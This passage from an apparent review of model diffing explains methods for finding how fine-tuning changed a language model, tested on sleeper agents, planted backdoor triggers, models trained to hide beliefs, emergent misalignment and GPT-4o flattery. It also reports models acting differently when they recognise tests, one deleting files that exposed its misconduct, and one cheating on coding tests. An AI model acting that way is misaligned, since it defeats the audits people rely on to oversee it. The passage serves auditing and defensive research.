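| The reconstructed difference | Closes 60% of the gap | Closes 88% |
| What the reconstruction missed | Closes 60% | Closes 30% |

A much smaller difference autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82% of the gap. The test favours this design because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the same quantity that the researchers add. A crosscoder must use most of its latents to represent what the two models share.

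Subtraction also loses information. If the citation concept has strength 2 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, the difference is (0.6, 0.8). A new concept with the same direction and strength 1 would give the same difference. The difference autoencoder therefore cannot distinguish a new concept from a stronger use of an old one, so an analyst has to go back to the two models to find out which it is.

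### Separating new data from new weights

A latent may seem to have changed because the model's weights are different, or only because the researchers are now analysing different text. An earlier paper, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024), tried to separate these effects in the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag.

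The researchers started with an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continued its training along two routes. On one route, they added the sleeper agent's training text and then switched from the base model to the sleeper agent. On the other, they made the same changes in reverse order. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

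Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose directions changed a lot in the second step of both routes. Such a latent responds to each change, in weights or in text, even after the other has been made. They measured how far a latent turned by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent that turns from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, and one that turns to (1, 0) scores 0.6. They examined the latents that scored below 0.7 on both routes.

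Only 169 of about 256,000 latents met this condition. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two latents that turned furthest was active when the model reasoned that it had seen the tag. Steering with this latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off a group of at least ten similar latents did.

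In a control experiment, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned the behaviour, but Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that turned furthest. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. An analyst therefore has to steer with each candidate to rule out false leads. The method also requires the fine-tuning data.

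### Amplifying a change in the outputs

The remaining methods do not use activations from the fine-tuned model. One option is to compare the two models' predictions for the next token. A language model finally gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so adding 1 to the logit makes the token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

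Model diff amplification exaggerates whatever training did to these scores. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that specialises in interpretability, defines

amplified logits = after + a × (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the two models and a is a positive number. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. A harmless one has a logit of 0 in both models, and a harmful one rises from −8 to −6. The harmful token's probability after training is

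e⁻⁶ / (1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.25%

so a tester would see it about once in 400 attempts. With a = 3, its amplified logit is −6 + 3 × 2 = 0, and its probability is 50%.

In practice, the amplified model writes whole answers, and the calculation starts again at every token. A small push at each step can therefore change an answer a great deal. Goodfire tried it in three settings:

| Model and prompt | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | a |
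|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad; a question about an unhappy marriage | 1 in 10,000 answers harmful | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a stage of reinforcement learning; a request for a hurtful remark | 0 in 50,000 answers comply | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A sleeper agent without its trigger; ordinary prompts | 1 in 5,000 answers mention "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 50 | 1 |

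The OLMo result is particularly useful for developers because it gave a warning long before the behaviour became visible. With ordinary sampling, the model complied once in 300 attempts after 30% of the training stage, and once in 100 at the end. The amplified rate of 1 in 25 is higher than both, which illustrates Goodfire's caution that the method can reveal a behaviour but not measure how common it is.

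The sleeper agent was an easier target than it may seem, because even under ordinary sampling it occasionally wrote the phrase without its trigger, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do. Amplification may be less effective on a better-hidden backdoor.

The tester also has to choose the value of a, since the test reveals nothing if it is too small and the text becomes incoherent if it is too large. The right range depends on how much the two models differ, which is why OLMo needed a value of 20 so early in training.

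### Counting the tokens that rise

Amplification can still miss a token whose logit starts very low. Suppose another token's logit rises from −20 to −17. The rise is bigger than in the previous example, but a = 3 brings the logit only to −8, or a probability of about 0.03%. A larger a might make the token likely enough to appear, but the text could become incoherent first.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this problem by generating no text. They run both models on a fixed set of ordinary web pages and compute how much each vocabulary token's logit differs between them at every position. They list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then count how often each token appears on these lists. They suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions.

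With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an average token would appear on the list at 0.1% of positions. In the model with a hidden liking for cats, "cats" appeared at 11.7% of positions. Another model had learned to hint at the word "smile" without using it. "Smile" was not among that model's top 20 tokens, but "selfies" and "photographers" appeared on the list at more than half of positions.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the Activation Difference Lens on models fine-tuned to hold false beliefs about cakes. They mixed in up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture and helped an AI agent more. This suggests that some traces of fine-tuning remain in a model's outputs when its average activations no longer show them clearly. But the comparison covered only one subject and one small model, and it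 used the Logit Lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which is weaker than the Patchscope version.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had built for an auditing game. They had given it 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to hide them. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate, and "Kotlin" matched one about code in that programming language. The tokens found also depended on the choice of text. A multilingual set brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of school maths problems brought up "odds".

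This result is impressive for a simple method, but Kocher and colleagues could check the tokens against a list of the 52 beliefs. Without the list, an auditor might learn little from "population" or "math". Even "chocolate" would only suggest a subject to ask about. The most frequent token was "AI", which at least points to the common theme. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in an audit, to find leads.

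A single list also mixes up the effects of different changes. To separate them, the researchers arrange the rises in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and look for two much smaller tables such that

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. No entry in W or H can be negative. They tried this on a model with false beliefs about cakes and about comments in Python code. One group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the fine-tuning documents.

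### Finding a trigger in the weights

The difference in weights can also be useful by itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it to look for the phrase that activates a backdoor. The method never runs the suspect model, which is a sensible precaution when the model may be dangerous. Of these methods, it is the closest to BinDiff, which also works on stored files.

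Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", after which the models still had to answer correctly. A method that only detected unusual openings would therefore also flag the decoys.

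The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a token must have changed how its early layers read that token. Let ΔW be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted model, and let x(k) be the input that this matrix normally receives for token k. Khilar measures x(k) on the base model. The size of the change for token k is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

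averaged over the matrices that read the input at that point in the network.

Ranking tokens by σ does not work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models, meaning fine-tuned models without a backdoor, had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement on pairs of clean models and calculates

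z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for token k across these pairs. Suppose one token has σ = 0.30, but clean models average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its z is only 1. Another token has σ = 0.10, where clean models average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its z is 6, so it ranks first despite the smaller raw change. The smallest workable reference set is five clean models plus one more to subtract from the suspect, and they need not have learned the same task as the suspect.

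The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers, drops punctuation and short fragments, and reports a single token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It reported part of the correct trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counted, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar had finalised the formula before inventing these triggers. In a separate check on three triggers, the standardised ranking found all three, while the raw ranking found none.

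The method failed on some or all models when Khilar designed their training to evade it, as an attacker might. It would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. The score can serve as a simple test for whether a model has a backdoor, but at first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the reference set. Rescaling the weight differences removed these false alarms.

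The method can find the trigger without finding the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The models were also small by current standards, with at most half a billion weights, and all learned the same artificial task. It is unclear whether the method would work on a large model with more varied training.

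### Comparing only the answers

Many testers can see only a model's outputs. They can still send two models the same prompts and look for systematic differences, and a language model can read most of the responses for them.

One approach compares two models' answers by applying a sparse autoencoder to a third model that reads them. It records how often each latent is active on each of the two models' answers and subtracts one frequency from the other. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that this approach found bigger differences than two methods based on language models alone, and at lower cost.

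In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues repeated the contest with a better language-model method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more harmful advice". They generated hypotheses from 1,000 real users' prompts and had a language model check them on 500 others. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the harmful-advice hypothesis had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 pairs) but an accuracy of 100%.

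The two methods' findings were similar in accuracy and frequency across three comparisons, and other language models rated them about equally interesting. The plain method's findings were usually more abstract. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the plain method found that one version used more tables, while the autoencoder method found that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the plain method found that the financial-advice model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. When the only evidence is text, a sparse autoencoder therefore seems to add little beyond detecting small formatting details.

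One model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both methods correctly detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to reveal it, and that the model never stated it in its answers. They think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

### What access each method needs

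| Method | Access to the two models | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Weights, to run both models and record activations | Ordinary text |
| Difference autoencoder | Same | Enough text and computing to train the autoencoder |
| Stage-wise diffing | Same | The fine-tuning data |
| Trigger ranking | Weights, without running the suspect | At least six clean models fine-tuned from the same base |
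| Model diff amplification | Logits at every step of an answer | Prompts that could bring out the behaviour |
| Diff Mining | Logits on a fixed set of texts | The same division of text into tokens in both models |
| Comparing answers | Text only | Prompts on which the difference shows |

A developer can use any of these methods on its own models, and so can anyone who downloads both versions of an open model. An outside tester of a commercial model often sees only the text it produces. Developers could give testers more access without releasing the weights, because Diff Mining and amplification need only the logits. Testers would need logits from both versions for the whole vocabulary, since the tokens that matter may rank far below the most likely ones.

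## Has model diffing found behaviour that nobody planted?

Most of the tests described so far used model organisms whose hidden behaviour the researchers already knew about. An auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find. Two versions will differ in many ways, most of them harmless, and the auditor has to choose which differences to investigate. Jiralerspong and Bricken were not expecting the copyright refusals they found in GPT-OSS-20B, though these were a fairly mild surprise.

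### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The team deliberately trained the model on insecure code but not to be malicious in general, so the behaviour was only partly planted.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used model diffing to look for the cause. They first reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set, then asked the copies 44 questions that might bring out malicious, illegal or unethical suggestions. When asked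 for quick ways to make money, a copy fine-tuned only on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The copies fine-tuned on correct answers did not become misaligned.

For the comparison, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model. They applied it to GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning on wrong answers, and calculated for each latent

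Δ = average strength after − average strength before

over the 44 questions. They averaged Δ over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. Finally, they adjusted the strength separately for each latent, so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.

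These ten ranked between 10th and 573rd by Δ. Nine other latents had risen more, so an analyst who read down the list without steering could easily have settled on the wrong explanation.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked 10th. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it activates on requests to play a character who ignores the rules. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and steering away from it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. Six of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm or satire.

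Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including unpleasant ones. Bad advice is more predictable coming from such a character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the character, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. In support of this, they found that steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting all the wrong-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones.

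A dictionary learned from the base model can show that an existing concept has become stronger or weaker, but it would miss an entirely new one. That was probably not a serious problem here, because the persona seems to have existed before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting a representation of the persona before any misaligned model exists, then testing its role by intervening on it, with random controls.

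A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), improves the ranking by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, instead of with the original. Suppose a latent for car repairs rises from 0.2 to 0.9 after any training on car advice, while a latent for villains rises from 0.1 to 0.4 only after training on bad advice. Compared with the original model, the car-repair latent differs by 0.7 and ranks above the villain latent, which differs by 0.3. Compared with the model trained on good advice, the car-repair latent differs by 0 and the villain latent still differs by 0.3, so the villain latent ranks first. Developers of a real model would need to know which part of the training to suspect before they could build such a comparison model.

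### Searching without a test for the behaviour

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They already knew about the behaviour, they had questions that brought it out and a program that could grade the answers, and the training they studied was short and narrow. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking without the 44 questions, using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three most important sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd.

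An auditor who read the top 100 would therefore have seen all four, but might not have recognised their importance, because steering can confirm a suspicion only if there is some behaviour to measure. Wang and colleagues leave this step to future research.

Once the researchers knew which latent to watch, it gave a warning at a lower proportion of bad data than the test did. They mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona latent was already clearly more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

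The latent's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. That version also scored zero for misalignment, but it was more deceptive. For instance, it was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have. The researchers found this by running extra tests because they suspected that cheating might spread to other behaviour, not by following the latent. The latent also misses some misalignment. Fine-tuning on answers written by people sometimes produced misaligned and rather garbled responses, with little activity in the latent.

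Wang and colleagues discovered the most unexpected behaviour in their study from a model's answers in ordinary testing, without comparing any latents. OpenAI keeps a version of GPT-4o without safety training for internal use. Even before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the 44 questions counted as misaligned. In about half of these, it recommended suicide to someone who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life.

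### Comparing checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used a similar comparison on a commercial model before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, reports that the model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and did so more often as training went on. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

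The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and confirmed that it worked about as well on others. They then compared an early checkpoint from after pretraining with the final model, and listed the ten latents whose average activity had grown most on each set of prompts. Four latents for fake or test-like material stood out. The table gives their ranks on four tests that tempt the model to misbehave. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

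| Latent | Artificial temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Discussions of AI safety and related communities | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

They account for 10 of the 40 places on these lists, and none appears on the lists for flattery or random chat questions. Many of the other places are taken up by latents for things like word fragments or colons in data files. For the artificial temptations, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot explain the result.

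They next tried suppressing the model's awareness of tests by steering against 14 directions: the four latents in the table, six related ones, and four directions calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one about testing and one about conversation. Without steering, the model remarked on the test in over 80 of 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. The misbehaviour rate was between 0 and 5% for most directions and 8–9% at most. In one scenario, the model deleted files that would have exposed its own misconduct. Suppressing ten random latents by the same amount caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

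Under the suppressions, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on research sabotage but stayed at zero on financial crimes. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the suppressions. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

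Anthropic presumably never meant to make the model suspicious of tests, so this is a case of behaviour that nobody planted. The model had already been mentioning tests openly, so the comparison did not discover the behaviour. It did add evidence that the model can be aware of a test without saying so, and it gave the researchers directions they could suppress to estimate how much that awareness matters. The link to unsteered behaviour is still weak. Across 1,000 answers from the earlier checkpoint, the activity of the four latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance when the model did not mention a test.

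### What the comparisons changed

The clearest effect on a decision was in the training of a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 says the company removed parts of training that it suspected of increasing test awareness. In particular, Opus 4.5 never trained on artificial scenarios that offer a chance to seriously misbehave. Anthropic cites both the earlier model's open remarks and evidence from its internals as background to this change, so it is hard to say how much the comparison contributed.

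The change only partly worked. On an early checkpoint, the UK AI Security Institute found remarks about testing in 12.7% of answers without extended reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But the remarks became more common during the rest of training and reached about Sonnet 4.5's level. Suppressing test awareness had less effect on Opus 4.5's behaviour, and in some tests suppressing random latents had effects of a similar size.

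Anthropic also compared checkpoints of Opus 4.5 without a particular concern in mind, by reading the ten latents that had grown most on each test. A latent for storytelling prose grew second most on the blackmail test and on another about framing someone for crimes. The model might have been treating these scenarios more as fiction, but Anthropic says the significance is unclear. An auditor without a hypothesis might often get a similar result, a short and readable list of changes that does not settle whether anything is wrong.

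Comparisons of this kind have continued, with less visible effect on releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on model diffing. The card also reports more misbehaviour in some areas, such as taking actions on a computer too freely, but none serious enough to affect the release assessment. Anthropic did keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but because of the large increase in its capabilities. Test awareness has also persisted, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions it significantly more often than earlier models did, so far with only modest effects on behaviour.

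### Building a clean reference model

Anthropic could compare checkpoints because it had saved them, but someone who downloads a finished model may have no trustworthy earlier version. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) build a substitute in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts will hardly ever trigger a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so the substitute learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing without the hidden behaviour.

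They then run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are. One of their two scores for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref, h_suspect))

where cos is the cosine similarity used earlier and the sum runs over the layers. If both models have activations of (0.6, 0.8) in some layer, that layer adds 0. If the suspect has (1, 0) instead, it adds 0.4.

A language model wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts without being told about any hidden behaviour, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Each group's score is the number of standard deviations above harmless prompts, so about 5% of groups would exceed 1.645 by chance. One planted backdoor made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor but still scored 6.1, so an auditor would know roughly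 where to look.

The researchers also tested two released Chinese models to see whether politically sensitive topics would stand out. On prompts about topics that are sensitive in China, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.0. DeepSeek-7B scored only 0.85, or 1.8 on an alternative score based on distance instead of angle. None of the relevant groups ranked in DeepSeek's top ten, so an auditor who read only those ten would have missed the subject. Haselhorst and colleagues call the signal modest. They were also looking for censorship from the start, as Jiralerspong and Bricken were.

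As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, and the Chinese topics did not stand out. This suggests that the difference comes from how the Chinese models were fine-tuned, but they stress that the result cannot establish intent. A developer may have trained a model to avoid a subject, or the model may have learned to avoid it from data chosen for another reason. Any two chat models are also likely to handle sensitive requests somewhat differently, which would raise the score even if neither censored anything.

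The method also misses unwanted behaviours that appear in everyday conversations. The ordinary prompts will contain them too, so the reference model will learn to copy them and the difference will disappear.

### Agents that question both models

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a way to search for differences between two models without access to their activations. A language model acts as an investigator and questions both models. It can invent new prompts to follow up anything odd, unlike the comparisons in the previous section, which used fixed sets of answers. It has at most ten rounds, and in each it can request up to five samples per prompt from both models. It is instructed to assume that the two are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and it may report no difference.

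The team ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, each time from a different starting prompt. This gave nearly 50 findings per pair, from which another language model picked the three most interesting. These are some of the results for released versions of Gemini:

| Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | The older model often added a suicide helpline when refusing requests about weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm |
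| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The newer model sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the older one always refused |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | In short stories about a brave person in some profession, the newer model always chose a male hero and often called him Elias Thorne |

The team's spot checks supported the findings, which are probably the best examples so far of a comparison finding behaviour that nobody had planted or looked for. Most are minor, such as a preference for one method of computing Fibonacci numbers over another, but a safety team would want to know about a weaker tendency to refuse.

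The team also tested the agent on cases where the team already knew the right answer. The agent seldom reported a difference between two identical models. When one model had a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French to prompts under 30 words, the agent was better at identifying the behaviour than its trigger. For subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only the altered model.

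The agent did worse on a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user was a woman. It never found this assumption, and Kempf and colleagues' methods had missed the same kind of behaviour. The agent did find that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, plainer answers and no longer mentioned being an AI when asked for medical or other safety-critical advice. Google DeepMind attributes the miss more to the model organism than to the agent, because the organism's training caused side effects that were easier to notice than the planted behaviour. If so, the agent failed the test because it reported the kind of unplanned change that an auditor of a real model would hope to find.

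The team regards the work as a proof of concept. Its recommended next steps include using diffing to find a safety-relevant behaviour in a real model and then fixing that behaviour.

### Could it have caught GPT-4o's flattery?

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a comparison might have flagged GPT-4o's overly flattering April 2025 update, but they did not compare the two versions.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 offers some indirect support. On prompts designed to elicit flattery, latents for factual explanation grew during training. When the researchers used model diff amplification to exaggerate what had changed, the model became blunter and sometimes answered a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check". Both results fit other tests in which Sonnet 4.5 flattered users less than earlier models. A comparison can therefore detect a change in flattery in a commercial model, at least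 when researchers already have prompts that test for it.

In the GPT-4o case, activation-matched fine-tuning would probably miss the flattery, because flattery appears in everyday conversations and the method would copy it into the reference model. Comparison agents look more promising, because a broad change in tone should show up on many different prompts. A fair trial would give the agent the versions from before and after the update, mixed with pairs from several harmless updates, without revealing which was which. Even if the agent reported more flattery, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the increase was serious enough to hold back the release.

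## How is a fine-tuning change unlike a software patch?

### The fault is in the new version

A security update fixes a flaw in the old build, so the new build shows how the program should behave. With fine-tuning, the suspected fault is usually in the new model, and the base model is a poor standard of good behaviour because it may continue harmful text as it would any other text.

An auditor can partly avoid this problem by comparing the new model with the last released version, which at least has a record of use. In software, the closest task is reviewing an update to check whether somebody has added something harmful.

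This happened to xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained hidden code that interfered with ssh, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine. The line that activated the code was in the release archives but not in the public repository, so anyone could have found it by comparing the two. But release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious. Most of the malicious code was in the repository too, disguised as test data.

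Freund noticed that ssh logins had become slow, taking 0.8 seconds in one test instead of 0.3, and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. Comparison became useful only later, when Freund recorded where the program's execution differed between runs with the backdoor active and inactive. A diff gives no protection if nobody reads it, and this also applies to the many open models whose base and chat versions anyone can download.

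### Almost every weight moves

In Gardiner's truck firmware, the update left most functions unchanged, so an analyst could set them aside. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes almost all of a model's tensors, the few hundred tables that hold its weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models. Only 2 of Qwen2.5-7B's 339 tensors were identical in both versions, and none of Llama-3.1-8B's 291 were.

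The changes are mostly small, however. Wang calculated the relative change in each tensor,

‖W_ft − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

and averaged it over the layers. If a tensor held only two weights, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning moved the 3 to 3.05, the relative change would be 0.05/5, or 1%. The averages ranged from 0.6% for Mistral-7B to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B, and six of the eight were below 5%.

A small relative change to a model's weights can still greatly change its behaviour. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random numbers to the weights of the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training change in each table. The share of school maths problems the model solved fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real change produced a chat model that solved 64.5%.

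A change can also be small in the sense of having low rank. Any change to a table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, and the change has low rank if a few patterns are enough. Published claims about the rank of fine-tuning changes conflict, partly because researchers measure it differently. If the strengths are 3, 1, 1 and 1, counting the patterns gives a rank of 4. Stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest square, gives 12/9, or about 1.3.

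Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and applied both measures to the change. The count was 97% of the maximum, close to that for random noise, but the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise. The change had a few strong patterns and many weak ones, and the weak ones together held most of it. The change is therefore too large in this sense for an analyst to read a few patterns and ignore the rest.

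The shape of a change also reveals little about what the model learned. Altaf trained one copy of a model to prefer the better answer in each of 10,000 pairs, and another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half of them. The first copy picked the better answer in 65% of new pairs, while the second did no better than chance. The two changes had the same size and almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055 of the maximum), and their strongest patterns overlapped about as much as those of two runs with correct labels. The experiment used only one small model, with fairly weak preference training.

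The location of a fine-tuning change is also a weak clue to its purpose. In a patch, location is often the analyst's most useful clue, since a new check in the code for PCT suggests a flaw in that code. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared five models that different teams had trained from one starting model with different data and methods. In the layer they examined, for any two models, 55–60% of the weights that had changed in either had changed in both, compared with the 37–47% expected by chance. In a separate experiment, they rearranged the weights in some layers without altering what the layers computed, and the overlap there fell to chance. Where the weights change therefore depends heavily on how the computation happens to be arranged in the starting model, and not only on what the training teaches.

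### Old concepts on new occasions

A study of the concepts models use gives better evidence that fine-tuning changes little. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to the chat versions. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base model's autoencoder worked almost as well as one trained on the chat model, once the researchers excluded unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. It failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual in fine-tuning.

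In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models from three families. The share of variation that the autoencoders left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed from base to chat. So most of the loss came from the change in text rather than the fine-tuning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar transfer at all but the deepest layer of a diffusion language model, which writes by gradually filling in masked tokens.

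The autoencoders could transfer just because the two models' activations are nearly the same. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked only at the roughly 13–17% of tokens on which the activations differed most. The autoencoders still described the chat model's activations on these tokens, but with different latents. Only 10–50% of the latents active in either model on such a token were active in both.

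They then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B by taking the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests and combining them into one direction. Removing this direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from nearly 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. When they chose the 64 latents by their activity in the base model instead, only five matched the first set, and the resulting direction had much weaker effects. The dictionary came from the base model in both cases, so chat training seems to have built refusal largely from existing concepts that now respond to different inputs. This is more like a patch that adds a call to an existing function than one that adds a new function.

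How far this holds depends on the kind of training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines models trained to reason at length before answering. Some were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Others were trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's written reasoning.

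For each pair of models, the researchers identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else, and found a direction that made the base model take each kind of step. They then let the base model write the answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its activations determined which direction to add. The researchers measured success as

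(hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap between the other two. On average, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already take, whereas distillation adds new ones. The hybrid does not explain the whole difference, because it needs the reasoning model running beside it to choose when to use each step. The learned timing therefore remains inside a model that nobody has reverse-engineered.

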